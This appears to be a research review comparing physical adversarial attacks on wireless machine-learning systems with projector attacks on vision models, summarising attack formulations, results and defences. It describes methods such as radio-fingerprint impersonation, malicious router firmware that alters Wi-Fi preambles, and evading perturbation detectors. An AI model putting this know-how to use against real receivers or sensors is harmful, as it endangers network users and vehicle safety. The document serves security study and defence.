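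Some adversarial perturbations must leave the signal readable. Adesina and colleagues describe transmitters that alter their own signals so that an eavesdropper's classifier fails to recognise them but the intended receiver can still decode them. Magmaw is designed to ruin the message, so it doesn't have to meet this requirement.

### One formulation for several attacks

*Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) combines the power and readability limits in a single optimisation problem. It considers two attacks on a neural network that classifies radio signals. In waveform jamming, the attacker adds a weak signal to another device's transmission. In waveform synthesis, the attacker waits until the channel is free and sends a packet, trying to make the network attribute it to a specific other device.

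With a for whatever the attacker chooses, both attacks have the form

maximise Σₛ Σ_c ω_c · f_c(zₛ) over a, subject to g(zₛ) ≤ 0 for every s

Here zₛ is one of several received signal segments, each of which includes the effects of the channel, and f_c is the probability that the network assigns to class c. Summing over s means that the attacker looks for one strategy that works on many inputs. The constraints g include a maximum bit error rate and a maximum energy, and an attacker can add others.

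The weights ω_c express the attacker's goal. An attacker who jams a transmission to make it look like class T gives T a weight of +1 and the true class a weight of −1. Raising T alone might not be enough, because if its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still classifies the transmission correctly. A "rogue" attacker, whose own device is one the network can identify, also gives that device's class a weight of −1 to avoid being recognised.

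Restuccia and colleagues solved the problem by turning each constraint into a penalty that grows while the attacker violates it, then following the gradient. For waveform synthesis, the attacker passes an ordinary packet through a short filter, so each transmitted sample is a weighted sum of the current sample and a few earlier ones. The weights are complex numbers, so the filter can change both amplitude and phase. Echoes in a room alter a signal in much the same way, and receivers have to correct for them, so a filtered packet has a good chance of staying readable.

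Restuccia and colleagues explicitly treat the readability limit as optional for jamming. An attacker who exceeds it risks discovery, and the victim may then switch to another frequency. In waveform synthesis, however, the packet must be readable, because the receiver would otherwise discard it.

In simulations with a classifier of 24 modulation schemes and no fading, waveform jamming reduced accuracy from 60% to about a third of that. Under fading with a strong signal, it reduced accuracy to about half. These experiments enforced the energy limit by capping amplitude. The researchers used the bit error rate much less than the formulation suggests. They checked it in one test of the altered aircraft beacons, but replaced it with a cap on the filter's weights for the attack on real radios described next.

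### Imitating a radio's fingerprint

Radio fingerprinting identifies a transmitter by tiny flaws in its circuitry, which are difficult to copy, so it should be hard to fool. Restuccia and colleagues tested this with five software-defined radios of the same model, all sending the same Wi-Fi signal in an office. Their neural network attributed 59% of the signals to the right radio. They then tried to impersonate these radios with five others.

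| What the impostors sent | Share of signals attributed to the intended radio |
|---|---|
| Their own unaltered signal | 20% |
| Recordings of the genuine radios | 30% |
| Signals filtered by FIRNet, weights capped at 1 | 79% |
| Signals filtered by FIRNet, 20 weights capped at 10 | 97% |

Guessing among five radios would succeed 20% of the time. Playing back recordings helped little, because a recording contains the effects of the path to the eavesdropper, and playback adds the flaws of the impostor's radio and the effects of a second path. With FIRNet, a network that learns the filter from the classifier's responses, the classifier identified impostors as the genuine radios far more often than it correctly identified the genuine radios themselves.

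This is strong evidence that fingerprinting alone can't authenticate a device, but the attacker had a great deal of help. FIRNet learned from the probabilities that the classifier returned for each transmission, which a real receiver doesn't broadcast. Restuccia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead use acknowledgements, which reveal only whether the receiver accepted a packet, but the 97% doesn't come from such a test. Adesina and colleagues point out that a wireless attacker usually can't query a classifier directly, the way one can query an online image service.

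The limit on the filter was also loose, since a cap of 10 allows a weight ten times as large as the one that leaves the signal unchanged. Restuccia and colleagues argue that the distortion stayed small because the average weights remained below one, but they give no bit error rate for this test.

The receiver equalised each signal before classification, using the training symbols to undo the effects of the channel. This should also undo most of a filter applied to the whole packet. The attack may have avoided this by altering only the data symbols, or it may have exploited the part of the filter that equalisation doesn't remove, but the paper doesn't explain which.

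Imitation was much less successful in a larger simulation with 500 Wi-Fi devices. The attacker could imitate some of the ten devices that the network recognised best, with success rates of 28%, 35% and 62% for three of them. The attacker could not imitate any of the ten that the network recognised worst, because they had no clear pattern to copy.

### Smoothness of CSI

Natural CSI changes gradually across subcarriers, over time and between antennas. Indoors, reflections arrive within tens of nanoseconds of each other, too close together to make neighbouring subcarriers very different. A person walking at 1 metre per second changes the length of a reflected path by at most 2 metres per second. At 5 GHz, that is about 33 wavelengths a second, so each cycle spans about 30 measurements when CSI is measured 1,000 times a second. Antennas a few centimetres apart receive signals along nearly the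 same paths, so their CSI is related.

A digital attacker can ignore all of this and raise one subcarrier while lowering the next. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, measured how much the attacker gains by doing so. They ran an improved version of PGD, once without restrictions other than an energy budget and once with four extra operations after each step:

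1. Mix each subcarrier's perturbation with those of its neighbours, giving less weight to more distant ones.
2. Blur the perturbation over time.
3. Mix the antennas so that they vary together as they do in the clean recordings.
4. Scale the result down if it exceeds the energy budget.

Suppose the perturbation alternates between +1 and −1 on successive subcarriers. If step 1 gives each subcarrier half of its own value and a quarter of each neighbour's, every +1 becomes 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and every −1 becomes 0 in the same way. A perturbation that is +1 on the lower half of the channel and −1 on the upper half stays almost unchanged. Smoothing therefore removes the freedom to choose the sign of every small shift separately, which made the attack on the linear stop-sign classifier so powerful.

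### What the smoothness rules do to an attack

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested five types of network on two collections of recordings. NTU-Fi was recorded in a laboratory, and CSI-Bench was recorded in ordinary buildings with commercial devices. Each has one dataset for recognising activities and another for identifying people. The table gives the share of recordings on which the attack succeeded. The white-box figures are averages over all five networks and four budgets, from 0.01% to 32% of the signal's energy. The universal perturbations had a budget of 10%.

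| Task and dataset | White-box, unrestricted | White-box, smoothed | Universal, unrestricted | Universal, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% | 59.1% | 30.3% |
| Activity, CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% | 72.3% | 20.5% |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 8.2% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% | 10.9% | 0.1% |

For activity recognition, the rules cut white-box success by half on one dataset and by three quarters on the other. The averages hide large differences between networks and budgets, with standard deviations of 23 to 45 percentage points. The attack also became slower. Against one network on CSI-Bench, success fell from 98.4% to 30.3%, while the time needed per recording rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds. (That is still fast enough for almost any purpose.)

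In the identification tests, smoothing the perturbations hardly changed white-box success on NTU-Fi and raised it slightly on CSI-Bench. The unrestricted attacker could also have used any smoothed perturbation within the budget, so the unrestricted search must have missed some that would have worked. At least some of these figures therefore depend on the quality of the search as well as on how much the rules restrict the attacker.

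The same may be true of the large drops in activity recognition. The attack smooths the whole accumulated perturbation at each of its hundred steps, so fine detail from early steps fades even if a single smoothing would have left much of it intact. The attack may therefore have followed stricter rules than the physics requires.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also conclude that identification is inherently more resistant to attack than activity recognition. The test can't establish this, because the two tasks faced different attacks. An attack on activity recognition succeeded if it caused any wrong answer, while an attack on identification had to make the system name a chosen person.

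Activity recognition remained vulnerable after adversarial training. Under an attack with 10% of the signal's energy, the retrained networks averaged 36.3% accuracy on NTU-Fi and 9.0% on CSI-Bench. For identification on NTU-Fi, the published accuracy is higher under attack (99.9%) than without one (95.8%). The 99.9% makes sense only if it measures how often the targeted attack failed, rather than how often the network identified the right person.

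### A digital stand-in for a transmission

In these experiments, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes added the perturbations to stored CSI without transmitting anything. They added them after the receiver's processing and before the network, as malware on the receiver could. They present the smoothness rules as a mathematical proxy for the channel and the receiver's filters, and list a comparison with real attack data as future work.

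The proxy can be wrong in both directions. It permits perturbations that no outside transmitter could deliver reliably, because it includes no random phase or unknown delay. It also forbids perturbations that a transmitter can produce, because it requires the smoothness of CSI that comes from walls and bodies. A software-defined radio can send a strong symbol on one subcarrier and a weak one on the next, which creates a jump between them in the receiver's CSI.

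The rules therefore constrain an attacker mainly when the receiver enforces them, either by smoothing the CSI before it reaches the model or by rejecting CSI that looks unnatural. Many systems do some smoothing to reduce noise. For a system that does neither, the figures from unrestricted attacks may be closer to the truth as far as smoothness is concerned. Unrestricted attacks probably do overestimate real-world vulnerability, if only because of distortion, but Gopalakrishnan and Hailes go too far in concluding that these attacks "drastically overestimate" it.

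### One antenna against several

An attacker with a single antenna, as in RAFA, can't adjust the perturbation separately at each of the receiver's antennas. The receiver doesn't have to enforce this limit. Suppose a model errs if the perturbation is +1 at one antenna and −1 at another. If the attacker's signal reaches both antennas with the same strength and phase, the attacker can produce +1 at both or −1 at both, but not +1 at one and −1 at the other. Moving the transmitter might help if it changes one path enough to reverse the sign at one antenna.

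The third smoothing step only roughly imitates this limit, because it makes the antennas vary together as they do for the legitimate transmitter, while a real perturbation would follow the paths from the attacker's location. Adesina and colleagues note that attackers can increase their effect by using several antennas, but this requires more equipment and more channels to estimate.

A device that alters its own training symbols is similarly restricted, because each change scales the signal at every receiving antenna by the same factor. The table compares the two kinds of attacker.

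| Rule | Outside transmitter | Device that alters its own signal |
|---|---|---|
| Low power | Needed to avoid being noticed as a jammer | The total power can be normal, but large changes to single symbols cause errors |
| Staying in the channel | Filters remove the rest | Same, and the device's own packets may fail |
| Readable packets | Needed for stealth, unless the aim is to spoil the message | Needed in nearly every case |
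| Smooth CSI | Only if the receiver smooths or checks it | Same |
| Several receiving antennas | One free complex number per subcarrier for each transmitting antenna | Same factor at every antenna for each symbol changed |

### Magmaw and unknown protocols

A perturbation aimed at data transmissions must also work even though the attacker can't see which settings the victim is using. The victim may switch between QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM as conditions change, use more or fewer symbols for the same picture, and assign the symbols to subcarriers in an unpredictable order. Chang and colleagues trained Magmaw's generator on substitute systems with all these settings. They repeated each perturbation until it covered the longest possible message, and shuffled it across the subcarriers during training so that it wouldn't depend on any particular order.

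They tested the attack at 2.4 GHz with three software-defined radios, one each for the transmitter, receiver and attacker. The attack reduced picture quality by up to 5.68 dB more than an ordinary universal perturbation did, and by up to 4.85 dB more than one trained only for unknown timing and phase. Accounting for the victim's protocol as well as the channel therefore made the attack much stronger. Video quality fell slightly more than still-picture quality, probably because the video system builds each frame from earlier ones, which carries the damage forward.

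When the receiver fed the damaged video to a classifier, the attack succeeded in 81.6% of cases on average, although the attacker had no access to the classifier's parameters. Picture quality still fell by up to 5.88 dB when the pictures were encrypted, because the perturbation acts on the symbols that carry the encrypted data.

The setting favoured the attacker. The receiver had only one antenna, so a single transmitting antenna was no handicap. The researchers also trained on 2,000 channels they had measured by moving the attacker's antenna around, which gave them a good idea of the paths to expect.

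### Defences against Magmaw

Chang and colleagues tried several defences in which the defender knows the design of Magmaw's generator but not its parameters. Adversarial training failed to protect the systems and lowered their quality when there was no attack. A detector meant to tell altered signals from clean ones did only slightly better than guessing. Given one of each, it scored the altered signal higher in 54% to 57% of cases, even after additional training on new signals. It did better against a version of Magmaw trained without a term that rewards stealth, catching about 75% of those perturbations.

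Another defence, which generates a perturbation like the attacker's and subtracts it from the received signal, made matters worse. If the two perturbations are unrelated, their powers add even though one is subtracted.

A defender who knew the exact perturbation, the attacker's channel and the timing could cancel the attack completely. Without knowing the timing and the frequency offset, the same defender reduced the attack's effect by at most 21%, because the rotating phase is as much of a problem for the defender as for the attacker. If the defender subtracts a copy that is perfect except for a phase error of φ, the remaining signal has 2 · sin(φ/2) times the original amplitude. At 60 degrees the subtraction gains nothing, and any larger error makes the perturbation stronger.

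These tests are more thorough than most because they include defenders with unrealistically good information. They do not show how well Magmaw would work against a receiver with several antennas, which could try to suppress signals from the attacker's direction.

### Altered preambles

The attack in *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* must keep the packets readable, because its victims would notice a failing network. The attacker installs malicious firmware on a Wi-Fi router, for example through a fake update. The router then multiplies the training symbol on each of 52 subcarriers by a chosen factor.

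The researchers first checked that the CSI follows these factors. On one subcarrier with a normal amplitude of 1.19, factors of 0.5, 2 and 3 produced amplitudes of 0.65, 2.35 and 3.59, all within about 10% of exact proportion. They also tripled the subcarriers one at a time, which produced the kind of jump that the smoothness rules forbid.

The attack limits the factors to between 0.5 and 3. A negative factor would shift the estimated phase by 180 degrees, so the receiver would read the data on that subcarrier with its sign reversed. Factors close to zero let noise swamp the training symbol, and in simulations the share of lost packets rose as the factor shrank. Very large factors can also cause decoding errors, because they make the receiver read the data symbols as weaker than they are.

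A second limit, which caps the overall change at 5% of the CSI's size, is hard to reconcile with the first. If all subcarriers are equally strong, multiplying just one by 1.5 changes the CSI by 7%, so the cap would rule out factors of 2 or 3. The published algorithm seems to apply the cap to each update separately, which would let the total change grow well beyond 5%. This makes the attack's strength difficult to compare with the budgets of Magmaw or RAFA.

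In the main test, 35 volunteers performed six activities, such as walking and squatting, in an apartment, an office and on a balcony. The router and the receiver were software-defined radios 2 metres apart. The attack made the model output a chosen activity in 90.5% of the recordings and a chosen person in 83.8%. Without an attack, the model produced those outputs by mistake in about 1% of cases or less. Success rates were close to 100% in digital tests, so transmitting the signal through the room lowered them by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. That drop is small for a wireless attack, which supports the idea that altering one's own packets avoids most of the distortion.

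Packet loss rose from 14.2% to 16.2%. A rise of two percentage points is easy to miss on a link that already loses one packet in seven, but it might stand out on a link that loses few. Faster connections, which pack more bits into each symbol, would also tolerate less error in the channel estimate.

The attack's success depended much more on knowledge of the model than on the room. Perturbations computed on a model trained with other people's data succeeded in 66% of cases, and those computed on a slightly different network in 49%. Against two quite different architectures, the rates were 20% and 27%, not far above the 17% expected from guessing among six activities. The attacker needs control of the router and a close copy of the victim's model.

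The researchers suggest defending against the attack by looking for unusual statistics in the phase of the CSI. Checking for jumps between neighbouring subcarriers seems at least as promising, since this attack does nothing to prevent them. An attacker who knew about the check could smooth the factors, but would then face the losses that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured.

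## Are vision attacks less constrained?

An attacker with a projector doesn't have to keep packets readable, stay inside a radio channel or allow for someone else's oscillator. This may explain why several wireless researchers regard vision as the easier target. Their published claims are narrower, and some compare edited image files with real radio signals.

### Who makes the claim

Liu and colleagues wrote in their RAFA paper that vision has "less signal distortion and hardware imperfections" than the wireless setting. They made this claim in one sentence of their review of earlier work and gave no measurement to support it. The claim covers distortion and equipment, but not daylight, visibility or other possible limits. It follows a list of seven works, including the printed turtle, the eyeglass frames, the stop-sign stickers and a sticker on a camera lens. None of the seven uses a projector.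 SLAP had appeared two years earlier but isn't in the RAFA paper's reference list, so the claim is hardly a considered judgement on projected light.

Restuccia and colleagues name two differences between vision and wireless attacks. Vision algorithms assume that the classifier receives the altered input "as-is", whereas the channel changes a radio signal on the way. The radio signal must also remain decodable. They add that wireless attacks are significantly more challenging because the channel keeps changing, while vision is "stationary". The attacks in the vision papers they discuss in that passage all edit image files.

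Gopalakrishnan and Hailes likewise contrast radio attacks with the unconstrained digital noise common in vision research, which they call highly unrealistic for radio. Such noise is just as unrealistic in a physical attack on a camera pointed at a stop sign.

### Two comparisons that look like one

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, were more careful. They sorted attacks on radio classifiers by where the perturbation enters:

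- **Direct access:** the attacker changes the numbers inside the receiver. Flowers and colleagues put the attacks usually studied in computer vision here.
- **Self protect:** a transmitter alters its own signal, so signal and perturbation travel together.
- **Cover:** a separate device sends the perturbation, which meets the signal only at the receiver.

Physical vision attacks fit this scheme too. A person who wears adversarial eyeglass frames alters their own "signal", while a projector aimed at someone else's sign is most like the separate device.

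Comparing an edited photograph with a transmitted perturbation mixes direct access with the other two categories. The reverse mistake would be to compare SLAP with the simulated attack in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), which adds a perturbation right at the receiver's antennas with perfect timing and frequency. That comparison could suggest that radio attackers face no obstacles, but the paper describes its result as a vulnerability of the receiver model rather than a realisable attack over the air. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) makes a similar point about radar, where digitally computed perturbations tend to fail after a time shift, a phase rotation and added noise.

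Testing the claim requires comparing physical attacks with other physical attacks. Even then, "constrained" is ambiguous. Lovisotto and colleagues call physical vision attacks "more constrained" than digital ones, while *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) calls them "more unconstrained and conspicuous". Both are right, because physical and digital attackers can each make changes that the other can't.

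For physical attacks, the case that vision is less constrained has four premises, which wireless researchers have mostly put forward separately:

1. Light reaches the camera with less distortion than a radio perturbation suffers on its way to the receiver.
2. The vision attacker can see the target and predict the model's input.
3. A projected pattern needs no timing against the signal.
4. An image has to satisfy fewer rules than a radio signal.

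### Distortion on the way to the sensor

A projected pattern combines with the sign's own light at the sign's surface, and both then travel to the camera through the same air, windscreen and lens. Only the path from the projector to the sign is separate, and the attacker can film what happens there. In RAFA, the attacker's signal and the legitimate one first meet at the base station's antennas, where the attacker can't measure anything.

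*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) points out that even a small channel effect can make an attack fail if it pushes the received power just below what is needed to change the classifier's output. Ambient light has much the same effect on a projection, but the radio channel can also reverse a perturbation's effect by shifting its phase.

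The radio channel is much simpler. It is linear, so doubling the transmitted perturbation doubles what arrives, and RAFA's attacker could estimate the channel just by listening to beacons. Projected light goes through several non-linear steps, and the attacker can't produce some colours at all. Radio equipment isn't perfectly linear either. Flowers and colleagues mention amplifiers that distort the perturbation, filters that remove high frequencies and converters that round it to fixed steps. Still, an attacker can correct for a linear channel more easily than for a saturated pixel.

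The simple form helps only while the channel stays the same, and the attacker still doesn't know the phase between the two transmitters. The premise seems right for a flat, pale object in dim light. In bright sunshine the premise hardly matters, because the pattern has almost no contrast left to distort.

### Predicting the input

Bahramali and colleagues state the second premise explicitly, writing that an attacker usually knows the input beforehand in image classification, whereas a wireless attacker doesn't know the signal they will perturb. An attacker can indeed study a stop sign for as long as they like, and all American stop signs look nearly the same.

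But an attacker who can see the sign still doesn't know exactly what picture the car will take. An earlier version of the stop-sign sticker paper, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), lists distance, angle, lighting, weather, and debris on the sign or the camera as sources of variation. SLAP's optimisation had to find one pattern for many possible pictures, just as RAFA's had to find one perturbation for many possible client channels. The technique came to radio from vision. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) adopted universal perturbations to drop the assumption that the attacker knows the exact input.

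The vision attacker has less variation to allow for, since every view of a stop sign contains a red octagon with the same four letters, while two clients in the same room can have very different channels. The radio attacker's one advantage is that the preamble is public and exact, whereas the vision attacker doesn't know in advance what background a car will see behind a sign. In RAFA's simulation, not knowing the input reduced the attack's effect by a little under a third, which is a real handicap but a smaller one than the premise suggests.

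Adesina and colleagues also count the ability to query an online service as an advantage of vision attacks. But an attacker at the roadside can't see the probabilities from the network inside a car, and can only watch whether the car brakes, much as a wireless attacker can watch for acknowledgements.

### Timing, flicker and rolling shutters

SLAP needs no synchronisation with the camera, because a steady projection works whenever the camera takes a picture. Timing weakens radio attacks whether or not the attacker synchronises. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) compares an attacker who transmits continuously, ignoring the timing, with one who waits for a packet, synchronises with it and then transmits, with an added delay of up to a millisecond. The synchronised attack did better, but it missed the start of each packet and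 was weaker than a perturbation that covered the whole signal.

The best objection comes from attacks that use flickering light, because the position of the stripes in the picture depends on when the exposure starts. Sayles and colleagues couldn't know this offset, so they averaged over the possible values, as RAFA's designers did.

Timing requirements are stricter when the attacker wants particular stripes on a particular object. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) presents an attack that lights a sign with a flickering LED. If the LED's frequency doesn't match the camera's, the stripes roll up or down the sign. The attacker also needs to keep estimating the sign's position and size in the victim's picture, because the flicker puts stripes on particular rows of the picture and the sign moves across those rows as the car approaches.

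Even so, the timing problem is far milder in vision. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021), which covers attacks that shine a laser into the camera, gives the example of a camera that runs at 30.0025 frames per second instead of 30. A pattern set for exactly 30 would take 400 seconds to drift through one frame. A radio perturbation with a 5 kHz offset drifts through a full turn of phase in 0.2 milliseconds, two million times faster. The camera's clock is less accurate, with an error of 83 parts per million against one for the radio, but the error matters less because the camera repeats its cycle 30 times a second and the radio wave five billion times.

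Hitting chosen rows is harder than controlling this drift because the attacker must know exactly when the camera starts each row, which normally requires access to the video feed.

Rolling shutters therefore make timing a constraint only for attackers who choose flickering light, usually to hide the attack from people. A steady pattern from an LCD projector, like the one used for SLAP, avoids the problem. Some other projectors show red, green and blue one after another, so timing could matter at very short exposures. For projectors, this premise has the most support of the four.

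### Rules for images and rules for people

Images have fewer rules than packets in the narrow sense of what counts as valid. Any grid of values from 0 to 255 is an image, so a camera never rejects a picture as invalid, whereas a receiver may discard a packet it can't decode.

Human perception sets most of the constraints on physical vision attacks. Drivers should still be able to read the sign, and an odd change in its colour should not draw attention. For wireless attacks, Flowers and colleagues replace human perception with the bit error rate. An attacker can calculate the bit error rate in advance and include it in the optimisation, whereas no formula reliably predicts what a passer-by will notice.

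Some wireless constraints are also fairly easy to satisfy. To make their perturbations resemble ordinary noise, Bahramali and colleagues trained the perturbation generator against a second network that was trained to distinguish the two. That network's F1 score, which combines the share of perturbations detected with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.99 to 0.6, where guessing would score 0.5. The attack lost only a little of its strength as a result. Cao and colleagues designed WiIntruder so that one basic perturbation produces several different transmitted patterns, which makes it harder to recognise.

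Attackers who want to spoil the message, such as Magmaw's, can ignore readability. The premise is therefore true of the sensors, but it doesn't show that a projector attacker can avoid detection more easily.

### Limits that apply mainly to light

A radio attacker largely avoids several of the projector attacker's worst problems. Sunlight doesn't drown out a Wi-Fi signal. Radio waves pass through many walls, though with some loss, so the attacker could sit in the next room. Passers-by can see a projector and its pattern, but not a radio perturbation.

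Daylight limits projectors more than it limits light attacks in general. The laser in *They See Me Rollin'* shines straight into the camera, so it doesn't have to compete with sunlight on a painted surface. The attack works better in bright scenes, because the camera then shortens its exposure and each pulse affects fewer rows.

Movement of the camera or receiver also makes light attacks harder, but it is a bigger problem for radio. In SLAP's road test, the camera moved about 11 metres while the pattern stayed on the sign. If a 5 GHz receiver moved 11 metres straight towards a transmitter, the phase of the direct signal would go through more than 180 full cycles, and the reflections would change as well. Jiang and colleagues used a neural network to generate a new perturbation as the target's channel changes, but only in simulation.

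A lit sign reaches every camera that faces it, and the attacker needs no separate measurement for each. Reaching several victims at once is therefore not unique to radio, although it is often listed as a strength of radio attacks, such as the broadcast attack that Kim and colleagues simulated.

Radio attackers have another option that projectors lack, the full-duplex radio, which can transmit while it receives. In principle, it can send back an altered copy of the victim's own signal. The copy can keep the original's frequency, which would remove the rotating phase that hampers an independent transmitter. According to Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, full-duplex radios are used in WiAdv, an attack on a system that recognises hand gestures from Wi-Fi signals. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) reports that WiAdv succeeded in more than 70% of attempts without access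 to the model's parameters, and kept working in different environments.

The table compares a projector aimed at an object with a radio transmitter separate from the victim's devices.

| Constraint | Projected light | Radio perturbation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed effect | Can't happen through phase | Happens when the phase is wrong | Physics, and RAFA tests that left out the phase |
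| Path to the sensor | Attacker can film the result on the object | Attacker must estimate the path or train on many | Filmed tests for light, over-the-air tests for radio |
| Daylight | Removes nearly all contrast | No effect | Tests at several light levels for light, physics for radio |
| Surface or surroundings | Dark, shiny and strongly coloured surfaces restrict the pattern | Reflections can cancel parts of the perturbation | Tests on a few objects for light, simulation for radio |
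| Line of sight | Needed to the object | Often unnecessary | Physics, but one radar attack did need it |
| Movement | Changes the view gradually | A few centimetres can change the perturbation | One road test for light, calculation and simulation for radio |
| Unknown input | Known object, unknown view | Known preamble, unknown client channel | Transfer of patterns to a real road for light, simulation for radio |
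| Timing | None for steady light, strict for chosen stripes | Bad timing weakens most attacks | Camera tests for light, mostly simulation for radio |
| Validity | Camera accepts any picture | Limits on power and band, sometimes readable packets | How the sensors work, and radio tests |
| Discovery | People can see the pattern and the equipment | People can't see it, but operators can measure it | No observer test for SLAP, automated detectors for radio |

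Counting the rows that favour each kind of attack wouldn't show which is less constrained, because some rows matter more than others. Daylight alone can rule out a projector at noon, however many other rows favour light, and the radio channel may be just as decisive for an attacker in a moving car.

### Missed frames, decibels and metres

The SLAP and RAFA results can't be compared directly to determine which attack was stronger. SLAP hid a stop sign in nearly every frame in dim light, while RAFA caused a 4-decibel loss in one system and added 0.71 metres of error to another.

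A frame counts as either missed or not, depending on a confidence threshold. Lovisotto and colleagues counted the sign as detected if the confidence was above 0.4 for Yolov3, 0.6 for Mask-RCNN and 0.5 for the two classifiers. A drop in Yolov3's confidence from 0.95 to 0.41 therefore counts as a failed attack, while a drop from 0.41 to 0.39 counts as a success. Measurements in decibels or metres reflect every small change, but they have no natural threshold for deciding whether an attack worked.

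One can turn errors in metres into a success rate by choosing a threshold for success. If success means at least one extra metre of error, RAFA succeeded against the localisation system in 30% of cases. But Liu and colleagues note that some safety-critical uses, such as autonomous driving, are sensitive to errors of 0.1 metres. With that threshold, the same data would give a higher rate. A 4-decibel loss is equally hard to classify as a success or failure, since it might ruin a video call on a weak link and go unnoticed on a strong one.

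The limits on perturbation strength differ even more than the results. SLAP's projector could add 800 lux to a sign that received 120 lux of ambient light, or 6.7 times as much light as was already there. RAFA's perturbation against the channel-prediction system had less than 5% of the client's power on average. Relative to the signal already present, the projector's maximum was more than 130 times RAFA's average. A wireless perturbation as strong as SLAP's would count as jamming. The two limits exist for different reasons. A network operator can measure excess power, while people may ignore a bright light on a street at dusk, so it would be unfair to call SLAP the cruder attack.

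The surroundings also affect the attack and the system under attack. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) simulates an attack under fading, timing errors, frequency offsets and loss over distance, and separates the damage done by the perturbation from the damage done by the channel. The attack stayed effective, but the channel could weaken it, and its advantage over earlier attacks was small under some conditions. The paper concludes that attack strength shouldn't be interpreted apart from the propagation environment. Similarly, a projector attack's success rate shouldn't be interpreted without knowing the light level and how often the detector misses the sign when the projector is off.

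Success rates for SLAP and for attacks on Wi-Fi activity recognition can't be compared directly, even though both are percentages. SLAP's rates are shares of video frames, while the Wi-Fi rates are shares of recordings several seconds long. Some of the Wi-Fi attacks also succeed only if the model names one chosen activity, whereas SLAP succeeds with any answer other than "stop sign".

### Attacking one system from both sides

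A fair test would use projected light and radio against the same system and measure the same kind of failure. None of the studies discussed here compares the two on a common scale, and such a study may not exist.

The closest work is in semantic communication, where one neural network turns a picture into radio symbols and another recovers the picture or its meaning. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) considers attackers who alter the picture before encoding and attackers who add a signal during transmission. Both kinds of attacker try to increase the same loss, which measures errors in the recovered picture, the final task, or a mixture of the two. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) has a similar setup with four conditions: no attack, a source attack, a channel attack, and both attacks at once.

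This measures the damage from both attacks on the same scale, but not the effort. The image attack has a limit on the size of its pixel changes, while the radio attack has a limit on its signal power. Brightness steps can't be converted to milliwatts, so a researcher can make either attack look stronger by giving it a higher limit. The image attack is also digital, so this is again a comparison between edited files and transmitted signals.

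A better experiment would put a projector in front of the camera and a separate transmitter near the receiver, then compare the damage at an equal chance of discovery. Researchers would estimate that chance by asking passers-by whether they noticed anything and by testing whether the network's operator could detect the transmitter with the usual monitoring tools. They could also compare the attacks at equal cost or preparation time. Any of these comparisons would somewhat favour one medium, but each is based on a constraint that both attackers face.
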